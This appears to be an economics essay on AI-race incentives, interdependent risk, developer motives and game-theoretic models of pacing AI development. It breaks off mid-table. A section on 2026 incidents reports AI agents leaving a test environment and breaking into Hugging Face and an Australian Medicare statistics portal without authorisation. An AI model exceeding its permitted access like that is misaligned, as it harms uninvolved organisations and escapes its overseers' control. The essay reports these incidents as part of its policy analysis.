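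Deliberate misuse adds a difficulty, because an attacker can choose whose carelessness to exploit. According to Heal and Kunreuther, the bombers of flight 103 presumably picked an airline in Malta because its security looked weak. They add that when some airlines improve their searches, terrorists turn to the rest, which gives the rest a stronger reason to improve. But if someone wants an AI system's help to make a pathogen, and ten of eleven developers refuse, the eleventh can still provide it. The resulting epidemic could reach the customers of all eleven, so the precautions of the ten may have done little more than delay it. Accidental loss of control is different, because each additional careful developer removes a separate source of danger.

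### How a few parties can tip the rest

When there are two stable outcomes, a group can move from the bad one to the good one without persuading everybody. In the invented example with a cost of 5, suppose that four of the eleven parties become careful. Each of the other seven now has six careless neighbours, which raises the return on its own care to 5.3, more than the cost. As more of them join, the return keeps rising until it reaches 10. If only three parties started, the return for each of the others would be 4.8, less than the cost, and nobody would follow.

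Fewer parties need to act before the rest follow when some are much more dangerous than others. Heal and Kunreuther describe a network of three computers, in which two have a 10% chance of catching a virus and spreading it and the third has a 50% chance. The loss is 1,000, and protection costs 85 for each of the two safer machines. While nobody has protection, it is worth only 45 to the owner of a safer machine. If the owner of the dangerous machine installs it, its worth to each of the other owners doubles to 90, and both follow. Change can also spread one party at a time, which Heal and Kunreuther call cascading. If protection cost the owner of one safer machine 95, that owner would install it only after the other safer machine was protected too, when it would be worth 100.

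A minimum critical coalition is the smallest group that can tip everyone else into taking precautions. Where each party's carelessness threatens all the others equally, as in a shared catastrophe, this coalition consists of the parties that impose the most risk. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling Interdependent Risks*, add that it is also the cheapest coalition that can tip the rest. For AI, this would suggest concentrating on the few developers with the most capable systems, since they probably create most of the danger and the others might then follow voluntarily.

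Starting with the dangerous party is difficult, however. In the network of three computers, the owner of the dangerous machine would gain at least 405 from protecting it, even with the others unprotected. An owner who still refuses must face a very high cost, which Heal and Kunreuther simply assume. For a leading AI developer, much of the disadvantage of caution is that it gives rivals time. Tipping also fails if the followers' own costs exceed pL. In the invented example with a cost of 20, the eleventh party would still refuse to become careful even if ten others had.

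Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the first push could come from fines, subsidies, regulation with outside inspectors, or pressure from a trade association. The International Air Transport Association, for example, could require its members to search all bags and to refuse transfers from airlines that don't. In the invented example with a cost of 5, a fine of a little over 1.5 would make care the better choice even for a party that expected everyone else to be careless. The authorities could drop the fine once everyone had adopted the precaution, because there would then be "no incentive to dismantle the system," as *At Risk*, a Wharton Magazine article on Kunreuther's work, puts it. With a cost of 20, the fine would have to start above 16.5 and stay above 10 permanently. Whether the world needs permanent enforcement or a temporary push therefore depends on how much safety costs a developer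 compared with what that developer could lose.

### Two incidents in 2026

In 2026, some AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, entered the computers of organisations that had nothing to do with their work. In July, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then reviewed its records for similar behaviour and in August found an earlier case, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. On 18 June, an agent looking up public spending on medicines during an internal test had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme.

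OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after its agent hacked a government health portal, by writing to a public mailbox for reporting security problems. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about the delay and the way the government was told. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also said an investigation would examine why the government's own systems had not detected the intrusion. The agent saw aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as calling the impact "relatively minor". He added that the agents' contacts with three other Australian sites appeared to have been entirely normal.

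These cases show that q is above zero for AI. One developer's precautions failed, and this harmed a government across the Pacific that had no say in the test and did not know it was taking place. The cases also suggest that the affected party may be slow to find out, which the model leaves out by assuming that everyone knows the risks.

These incidents are poor evidence about catastrophe, though. The damage was small and local, and the victims could repair it, whereas the model concerns a loss that ends everything at once. We can infer little about the chance that AI systems will escape human control altogether from an agent getting past the defences of an old statistics portal. The parties also didn't share the same risk. OpenAI suffered embarrassment and possible legal trouble, while others suffered the intrusion, so the incidents resemble the factory that pollutes a town downstream more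 than they resemble the plane. They also provide no evidence for the model's main prediction, that one developer's carelessness makes other developers less careful.

### Prevention and private protection

After the intrusion, the Australian government decided to move the portal's data to a newer, better protected platform. This is private protection, which shields the party that pays for it but leaves the danger unchanged. Searching one's own bags, or testing one's own AI system before release, is prevention at the source. As other people become more careless, private protection becomes more valuable and prevention becomes less valuable to the party that undertakes it. Suppose a shelter in the invented example would save half of a party's loss. The shelter would be worth nothing if all eleven parties were careful and about 34 if none were, while the private return on prevention would fall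 from 10 to 3.5. A group that becomes careless therefore has good reason to spend its money on shelters.

Private protection can also make things worse for other people. Kunreuther and Heal note that a visible burglar alarm sends the burglar to the house next door. They contrast it with LoJack, a hidden device for tracking stolen cars. Because thieves cannot tell which cars have one, it deters them from stealing any car, and owners who install it receive less than a tenth of the total benefit. A vaccine protects both the patient and the people the patient would otherwise infect. Once nearly everyone else is vaccinated, the last person gains little from it, which is the reverse of the airline case.

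What a party can do about AI risk depends mostly on whether it creates any of that risk itself. An ordinary citizen creates almost none. She can vote, choose her employer and object to what her employer does, but nothing she buys will make a catastrophe noticeably less likely. She can do a little more to protect herself. Stored food and water, some cash and copies of important documents are useful if power or payments fail, and good masks are useful in a pandemic, but none of these would help against extinction.

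A leading AI developer controls its own share of the danger, and all the calculations above apply to it directly. A supermarket chain that only uses AI is closer to the citizen's position, though its cybersecurity helps protect others as well as itself, because intruders kept out of its network can't use that network to attack anyone else. The chain can also hold more stock and keep a way to take payments offline, which it would probably want to do anyway because of ordinary breakdowns.

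A small state without a major AI developer has little dangerous AI development to prevent at home. Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan (2007) write in *The Economics of Security Externalities* that actions 5,000 miles away can now affect you tomorrow, and that no country can manage large risks alone. A small state can still protect its people against some dangers by stockpiling medicine and grain and keeping backup electricity systems. An island can close its border in a pandemic, as New Zealand did in 2020. But the state depends on other countries' precautions to protect it against loss of control of AI. It can only try to influence those countries, for instance through trade, diplomacy, or any data centres or specialised suppliers on its territory.

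### Fatalism

If a person expects others to cause the catastrophe anyway, being careful may seem pointless. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) makes a related argument about time. People value future benefits less partly because they may not live to enjoy them. The paper compares a yearly chance m that an individual dies with a yearly chance M that humanity becomes extinct. A selfish person treats the two risks alike and multiplies the value of next year's benefits by (1 − m)(1 − M), the chance of surviving both. For people who care about their descendants as much as themselves, in a population of constant size, the factor is 1 − M, because their descendants can enjoy benefits that they themselves do not live to see, unless humanity becomes extinct.

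Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to believe in a higher risk of extinction will become more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it. To use invented numbers, a benefit of 100 that arrives in thirty years is worth 97 today if M is 0.1% a year, but only 55 if M is 2%. Research that takes thirty years to produce results therefore looks much less attractive when M is 2%.

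This argument is theoretical, and Growiec and Prettner offer no data on whether people who fear extinction invest less. It works best for investments unrelated to the danger, such as pensions or coastal defences. It is incomplete for prevention, because a higher risk also means there is more risk to remove. Halving a yearly risk of 2% raises the chance that humanity survives the next thirty years from 55% to 74%, while halving a risk of 0.1% raises it from 97% to 98.5%. People who accept the higher figure have far more to gain from a measure that works, however impatient they are.

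Growiec and Prettner allow for this in a single exception. They write that the logic fails if people believe an intervention would lower the risk, and they suggest a pause in developing dangerous capabilities, or particular lines of safety research, as possible examples. The exception is broader than they make it sound, since hardly anybody proposes spending money on safety measures they expect to fail. In an earlier paper, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), they calculated that a planner acting for all of humanity would give up a large part of its consumption to avoid the danger.

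Unlike a planner for all of humanity, a real government has to consider what other governments will do. The earlier paper notes that even if the United States solved the problem within its own borders, the solution would fail if China and others did not cooperate. A government has a reason to act if it could remove some of the danger, but expecting others to create danger anyway weakens that reason. Its fatalism is then a belief about other governments, and it has the same effect as the careless parties in the invented example.

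## Whether those who take the risk bear enough of it

An AI developer who causes human extinction dies along with everyone else. Some people think this gives AI companies the same reason to be careful that the pilot in the earlier example has. If they are right, disputes about how fast the companies should go are mostly about how dangerous AI is, and there are no incentives for international rules to correct.

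Matthew Barnett made this case in May 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can. He was responding to Nate Sharpe's essay *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025), which argued that everyone might privately think the race is madness while nobody wants to be the one urging caution. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. Barnett replied that an unsafe system would kill the engineers and investors behind it too, so they cannot push the harm onto outsiders as a polluting factory does. He added that the main benefits, such as higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, would reach nearly everyone, whichever company got there first. He therefore thought that when companies weigh their own risks and benefits, they already account for much of the effect on society.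 In his view, they go fast because they expect less danger than their critics do, or care more about growth.

Barnett cited in support a model by the economist Charles Jones, in which society weighs faster growth against a one-time risk of extinction. But that model has a single decision-maker who acts for everybody, so it cannot show that rivalry is harmless. Barnett's case has to rest on his claims about real companies.

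Later in the discussion he narrowed it. He accepted that a small lead can separate enormous profits from bankruptcy, and that competition may push companies to take more risk than they otherwise would. He denied that this makes the best pace for society much slower than the actual one. He also pointed to incentives to slow AI down. A politician who restricts AI, for example, gets the credit while people all over the world wait longer for its benefits. So the disagreement is about the size of the incentive gap. Barnett favours speed, and in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026) he bases this largely on the medical and economic benefits he expects for billions of people alive today.

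### The deaths a developer leaves out

A purely selfish developer ignores the deaths of eight billion other people, but also ignores the benefits those people would receive. Suppose a faster schedule adds one percentage point to the chance of extinction, and everybody values their own life at $10 million. The added risk then costs each person $100,000. The developer and the public would both want faster progress if it brought each person benefits worth $150,000, and neither would if the benefits were worth only $50,000. Counting all eight billion people multiplies the costs and benefits by the same number, which doesn't change which is larger, so Barnett is right as long as developers get the same mixture of gains and losses as everyone else.

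Precautions upset this balance because the company pays for them while everyone gets the safety. If a delay lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would be worth $500 million in total to a company's 5,000 employees and $34 trillion to 340 million Americans. Barnett also counts the company's shares, which would become worthless in a catastrophe. If they are worth $1 trillion, a one-point reduction in that risk is worth another $10 billion, which is a generous estimate because shareholders who died would not be affected by losing their shares. The company would accept a delay that cost it $5 billion and refuse one that cost it $50 billion, though the public would gain hundreds of times as much from the second as the company lost.

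Real people are not purely selfish, but the gap can exist anyway. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by Katja Grace, gives two examples of people who care about humanity but still contribute to the danger. In one, a woman needs legal help and can pay $100 for an AI lawyer or $10,000 for a human one. She thinks that relying on such systems is gradually disempowering humanity, but her own case adds very little to the problem, so she hires the AI.

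The other person has to decide whether to deploy the largest model yet built, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it will endanger humanity. Suppose calling off the project would damage his career badly enough to take away a fifth of its value to him, and he values humanity's future ten times as much as his career. A 1% chance of losing that future then counts as a tenth of a career, which is less than the fifth he would lose by stopping, so he goes ahead.

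Grace's first example matters because Barnett's argument is about developers, while much of the pressure to deploy AI comes from customers. She also notes that the harm might take decades to arrive. Developers are like a pilot only if the plane could crash while they are still on it, so the risk to themselves restrains them least if people lose control of AI slowly.

### Gains that others do not share

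Some of the benefits of building AI first go only to the winner. In the example where faster progress costs each person $100,000 in risk and brings $50,000 in benefits, an employee whose shares would also rise by $1 million wants to go faster. Money is probably a weaker motive for the founders, because a billionaire has a very comfortable life to lose and another billion adds little to it. An employee who could become rich for the first time may therefore be more reckless than a founder.

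Power may matter more to the people at the top. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that Elon Musk helped to found and fund OpenAI largely because he feared what Google's leaders would do with AGI. Someone with that fear gains a great deal from winning, and a calculation about incomes and medicine omits that gain. Barnett answered that Musk is unusual, and that the heads of Google and Microsoft look more like ordinary executives who want market share and profit. But an ordinary executive also loses a lot by falling behind. The participant who cited Musk said that a company whose models are a few months out of date may lose money on every sale while its competitors earn margins of 50%.

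A longer life is different, because anyone of the same age would gain as much from it as the developer. Suppose that AI will bring cures that add 50 years to a life, and that hurrying raises the chance of extinction by five percentage points. If development is slow, an older person with 20 years left has a 20% chance of dying before the cures arrive, an expected loss of 10 years. Hurrying avoids that loss, and the added risk of extinction takes away only 3.5 expected years, which is 5% of the 70 she would have with the cures. A younger person with 50 years left will live to see the cures either way, so he loses five expected years from hurrying and gains nothing. An elderly investor and an elderly stranger may therefore both want faster development, while their grandchildren have reason to object.

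The other participant's main reply to Barnett was that a company considers only the risk it adds if a rival is going to create the danger anyway. If five companies could each gain an advantage over the others by adding two percentage points to the chance of extinction, each would compare those two points with the prospect of bankruptcy and go ahead. Once all five had done so, their advantages would cancel out and the chance of extinction would be ten points higher. This is a prisoner's dilemma even though every executive would die in the catastrophe. Each increase also makes the next one look small by comparison.

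A government could stop this among its own companies, but not between countries. Carl Shulman, who also commented on Sharpe's essay, thinks the American and Chinese governments have the power to prevent their companies from recklessly building AI that would overthrow them. But he expects that either government would need to be much more convinced of the danger before it acted while the other country was competing.

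### When the most optimistic developer decides

Barnett's own explanation of the race, that developers simply hold different beliefs, has a problem even if no developer is selfish. Suppose five developers all want what is best for humanity, and each could launch a project that would do more harm than good. If each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile, the chance that at least one launches it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If they decided by majority vote, the chance would be 6%.

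Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 article. When any member of a group can act alone, the group tends to act on the judgement of its most optimistic member, and this tendency grows with the number of members. They recommend that members talk to each other before acting or defer to the group. A developer that finds the other four have all considered and declined a project should suspect that it has missed something.

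Barnett replied that the curse is a worry only when the project is bad. If the project is good, it is more likely to happen when several people can go ahead, and giving each of them a veto would let any one of them block it. He is right, but nobody knows in advance which kind of project it is. Wrongly going ahead could cause an extinction, which nobody could reverse. Developers who wrongly hold back can change their minds later, although people may die in the meantime of diseases that AI would have cured.

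The curse is not quite a collective action problem, because the developer who goes ahead thinks the result is good. But before studying the project, all five developers would prefer a vote to a rule that lets any one of them act alone. So there is a case for a common rule even if Barnett is right that the companies differ only in their beliefs.

### What a selfish society would pay

Jones later asked a different question from the one in the model Barnett used. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he assumed that AI development will go ahead and calculated how much a society that cares only about people already alive should spend on making AI safer.

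The calculation starts from the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American government agencies use roughly that figure. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 10 or 20 years, this comes to between 5% and 10% of income a year, though it is worth paying only if the spending removes the risk. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the mortality rate was about 0.3%.

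Jones's main scenario has a 1% chance of extinction in ten years' time if nobody spends anything to prevent it. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He calculates that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows how the answer varies when he changes one assumption at a time.

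| Assumption | Best spending according to Jones (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|
| Main scenario | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk, not half | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable part, not half | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million, not $10 million | 8.3 |
| The danger comes in 20 years, not 10 | 10.2 |
| Society also values a future generation as large as the present one | 29.5 |

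Since nobody knows the right values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen ones, including a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in the remaining third, where the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

These percentages look much too high, even on Jones's own assumptions. He estimates that eliminating all the removable risk in the main scenario would be worth about 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% a year for ten years costs about 158% of a year's GDP and removes only two thirds of that risk. The model appears to compare ten years of spending with a value of life measured in single years of consumption. With the full ten-year cost counted, his equations give zero in every row of the table except the last, which is about 3%.

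The case for heavy spending is stronger if the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the existential risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. With a risk of 5% and everything else as in the main scenario, the corrected equations give spending of about 8% of GDP a year. A selfish society that believes the researchers should spend a great deal, while one that puts the risk at 1% should do so only if it cares about future generations or finds cheaper ways to make AI safe. The 8% is uncertain because nobody has data on how much spending a year's GDP on safety would reduce the risk.

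Even where the spending is worthwhile for society, a selfish citizen would not contribute voluntarily, because one person's money barely changes the risk. A large company can change it far more, but Jones does not think its incentives are right either. He writes that the actions of AI companies have "huge externalities", and that without intervention the result is almost certainly inefficient, meaning that another arrangement could make some people better off without making anyone worse off. He suggests, as one possibility, taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

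### Would trapped companies ask for limits?

Barnett proposed a test of his view. If AI companies wanted everyone to slow down but felt unable to do so alone, they would lobby for international limits that bound them all, and meanwhile move as fast as they could. In 2025 he knew of no such lobbying, which he took as a sign that the companies did not want a much slower pace.

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling its pace. The signatories included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported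 having the ability to slow development, while Meta declined to comment, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026).

Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models, and that an extra year or two spent on safety could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. He argued that coordination would give developers this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", as one would expect from someone who wants to slow down but fears being overtaken. Barnett's opponent in the 2025 discussion had similarly predicted that most company leaders who expected to build AGI would like a year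 or two for safety testing if they faced no competition, though not a permanent ban.

At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that would, among other things, make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later models. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström found the 14 days so inadequate that he was nearly speechless.

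In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) estimates that the legal wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day wait by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. He expects the postponed training run to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These are medians from a speculative model. Anthropic is asking for a legal wait that binds everyone and is four to six times as long as the one it accepts alone. If the request is sincere, this is what Barnett proposed testing for.

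The support from companies is weaker than it first appears. The July statement asked only for the means to slow down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes signatories with serious doubts, including a Google employee who thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good. Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, answered Amodei's September essay with "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he did not commit to any policy. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Amodei's legislative proposals are more detailed and contain more explicit limits than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian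 states to build AI first.

Some of what Amodei has asked for would slow only his competitors. He supports export controls on China, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* lists three bills he endorsed as ways to restrain China. Other requests could cost Anthropic money. He wants American states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with every regulation. But making any of these requests publicly takes little effort. A company would give better evidence by spending heavily to get a binding limit through a legislature, or by supporting a limit that meant it lost its lead.

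Anthropic also had commercial reasons to look responsible. It was preparing to go public when the September essay appeared, and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions the reading that the essay was marketing for the share sale. By November the shares were trading, and Michael Parekh (2026) noted in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that they rose about 8% in early trading after the second essay. A common speed limit can also help a company that is already ahead, because it makes overtaking harder. Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier, so both would benefit. None of this shows that Amodei is insincere, but a company that wanted only to protect its position might have asked for much the same things.

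Barnett could also say that the companies changed their minds about the facts. Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, but that faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents convinced him it was now necessary. But if only its beliefs had changed, a more worried company would slow down as much as it thought wise, without waiting for the others. Anthropic has slowed down a little and asked for a law to require the rest. Competition is the simplest explanation for why it hasn't slowed down further on its own, though the commercial motives may account for some of it.

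Barnett's test also misses risks that the companies are content to impose on other people, because it detects only a trap that they would like to escape. If AI companies all preferred a pace that was good for their shareholders and too dangerous for everyone else, they would have no reason to ask for limits, just as the owner of a polluting factory does not lobby for cleaner rivers. By Barnett's test, there would be no problem. Their requests for limits in 2026 suggest that competition has pushed them beyond the pace they would choose together, but even that slower pace could be faster than the public would choose.

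## Whether a shared catastrophe restrains rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union are usually thought to have avoided nuclear war because neither could expect to survive it. Many people hope that rivals in AI will likewise slow down together if one catastrophe could kill them all. The AI companies that asked for common limits in 2026 evidently did not think fear alone would be enough. Formal models of the race help explain why it might not be, though two recent ones give opposite results for a catastrophe that hits both sides equally.

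### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the model that most later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins.

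The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity and ranges from 0, when the teams don't care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Each of n teams then settles on s = µ/(en), or on full safety if that comes to more than 1. More teams mean less safety because a team's own recklessness matters only if it wins, and with many competitors it usually doesn't. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when µ is 1.5 and enmity is at its maximum:

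| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 70% |
| Only their own | 50% | 75% |
| Everyone's | 52% | 75% |

Knowing how capable each team is makes the race more dangerous, because a team that learns it is weak will take risks and a leader that sees a rival close behind will drop precautions to stay ahead. Halving the enmity between teams leads two teams without this knowledge to take every precaution, and with five such teams it cuts the chance of disaster from 70% to 40%.

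Adding teams can make an AI race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability affects who wins much more than risk-taking does. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals.

This model assigns a value of 0 to both a catastrophe and losing to a hated rival, so it can't be used to test whether a bad enough catastrophe would make rivals stop. Later models allow the catastrophe to be worse than defeat.

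### How the shared loss cancels

The finance researcher David Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference to when rivals deploy. His model, which he revised in May 2026, has two sides that could each deploy AGI. V is the value of a safe AGI, I is the cost of deploying it, π is the chance that it is safe, and D is the loss each side suffers if it isn't. D includes the deaths of the developers themselves. S is the share of V that goes to the side that comes second. The payoffs are:

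- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Tan expects the winner to take nearly everything, so S is about 0. To decide whether to lead, a side compares the two payoffs. Both include (1 − π)D, so it cancels and the difference is πV − I. A side therefore prefers to lead whenever V is greater than I/π, however large D is.

If I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 100, each side wants to deploy first once V passes 12.5, but deploying has a positive expected payoff only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π, which is 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If V is 20, the leader expects to lose 14 and the follower 20. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather lead and lose 14 than follow and lose 20. A planner who cared about both sides would count D twice and wait until V reached 62.5.

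Tan also shows that the suicide region grows with D. If D were 1,000, the region would run from 12.5 to 262.5. The lower limit stays at 12.5, so greater danger does not make either side deploy sooner, but it does make the consequences of the same decisions worse.

Greater danger does speed up the race when each side thinks it is more careful than the other. Each then sees an extra benefit in going first, because its own AGI would replace a riskier one. Tan calls this benefit the "saviour premium" and calculates it as D times the difference between the two sides' chances of safety. If a side puts its own chance at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.75, the premium is 5, and the V needed for it to go first falls from 12.5 to 6.25. If D doubled to 200, it would deploy even for no prize. Tan names Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk as leaders who have justified speed in this way, though at most one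 of them can be the most careful. Few leaders seem to think their rivals are safer, but a side that put its rival's chance at 0.9 would have a negative premium and would wait until V reached 25.

Tan contrasts AI with a nuclear standoff, where a government that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so the losses from a nuclear war are a reason not to attack. In the AGI race he describes, a side that holds back still faces the catastrophe its rival might cause.

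That contrast depends on Tan's explicit assumption that the race is already under way and the rival will keep going. His thresholds also compare payoffs at a single moment. He assumes that π rises as researchers spend more time on safety, but he leaves the value of waiting longer to future work. If both sides could wait, each would gain from the higher π, and the comparison between leading and following omits that gain.

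### When a pause pays

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) argues that a pause can be in a state's own interest if the catastrophe is bad enough. Two of its seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Their affiliation is relevant because the paper's answer depends heavily on the inputs, though it doesn't make the mathematics wrong. No journal had reviewed the paper when it came out in May 2026.

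Two states each choose to race or to pause. Their choice depends on four quantities:

- The capability gap is how far one state is ahead of the other.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where it doesn't matter who wins, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, C, is the harm to each state from a catastrophe, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1.
- The uncertainty, σ, is described as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. In the formulas somebody always wins, though, and a higher σ only makes it harder to predict who.

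Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that races moves faster but has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, while a state that pauses carries no such risk. They chose 15% as a middle figure between median forecasts of extinction, which are often around 5%, and the 31% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome that experts gave in an older survey.

They find four possible "worlds". In Preemption, the only stable outcome is a race. In Trust, a mutual race and a mutual pause are both stable, so the result depends on whether the states trust each other. In Safe Harmony, both pause. Subversion is the case where the leader pauses and the laggard races. For evenly matched states, their formulas give these ranges of C:

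| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |

A mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner gains less or luck matters more, and harder when racing is less dangerous. If racing carried a 5% risk, C in the first row would have to exceed 2.9, up from 1.6, before a mutual pause could hold.

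Subversion arises only when one state has a clear lead. Suppose C is 2 and the leader's advantage is slightly larger than the speed the laggard could gain by racing. The laggard has a 12% chance of winning if both states pause and a 38% chance if it races alone. That increase is worth the added danger to a state that would otherwise very likely lose. The leader would still rather pause, because it will probably win anyway and racing would add risk.

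The model makes a pause look better than a real one would be. In the model, a mutual pause ends with one state safely building superintelligence, and the delay does no harm. In practice, a pause might end with the technical problems unsolved, or last so long that people die of diseases AI would have cured.

The results are also hard to reconcile with how governments behave. Most people would probably consider extinction much more than nine times as bad as missing a victory. A government that agreed and believed the risk was 15% should pause in any of the three settings, even while its rival raced. No government has paused, so either leaders think the risk is much lower, or they value victory much more, or the model leaves out something important.

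Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm from an AI catastrophe is rising, and point to open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that followed it. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. This is decent evidence of what scientists and voters think, but weaker evidence of what the leaders who would have to order a pause think.

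### What the rival would do anyway

The two papers differ less than their conclusions suggest. To see why, let r be the chance that the rival deploys anyway, at the same risk, if a side holds back. Neither paper uses r, but it is easy to add to Tan's payoffs. With nothing for second place, a side that holds back expects to lose r(1 − π)D. Deploying therefore pays if

πV − I > (1 − r)(1 − π)D.

With the same invented numbers as before, V must exceed the following values:

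| Chance that the rival deploys anyway (r) | If D is 100 | If D is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.9 | 15 | 37.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 137.5 |
| 0 | 37.5 | 262.5 |

The top row shows Tan's result, where the size of the catastrophe has no effect. In every other row, a worse catastrophe makes a side more reluctant to deploy. The worse the catastrophe, the less a side needs to doubt that its rival will deploy to become reluctant itself. If D were 10,000, even a 1% chance that the rival would also hold back would raise the threshold to 37.5.

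In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses lowers the risk even if its rival keeps racing. When σ is 0.1, their formulas give the racing state about an 82% chance of beating an evenly matched state that pauses. One state's pause therefore cuts the risk from 15% to about 12%, which is like setting r at 0.82. A large enough C makes even this small reduction worthwhile. If both states pause, the risk disappears.

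The dispute is about whether one side's restraint lowers the total risk. The answer hardly matters to people who expect very little danger. If π is 0.99 and D is 100, the threshold is 10.1 when the rival is certain to deploy and 11.1 when it is certain not to. An optimist and a pessimist can disagree about how fast to go even if they agree about rivals.

The number of rivals also affects r. If each rival has an independent 30% chance of going ahead, r is 30% with one rival, 66% with three and 83% with five. This is another reason to encourage teams to merge, as Armstrong and colleagues advise.

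Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster short of extinction, would not slow the race, because it would only raise people's estimate of D. This holds if r stays at 1, but a disaster that frightens both sides could also lower r by making each expect the other to stop. The attack on Hugging Face helped change Amodei's mind about slowing down, but he still wanted limits that also applied to Anthropic's rivals, which is consistent with believing that r was high.

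### A prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game

Much of the literature argues about which game the great powers are in. Tan's payoffs contain both games once each side has the option of holding back for good. Here are the best choices with I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 100:

| Value of AGI (V) | If the rival holds back | If the rival is about to deploy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 12.5 | Hold back | Let it go first | Nobody deploys |
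| 12.5 to 37.5 | Hold back | Deploy first | Assurance game |
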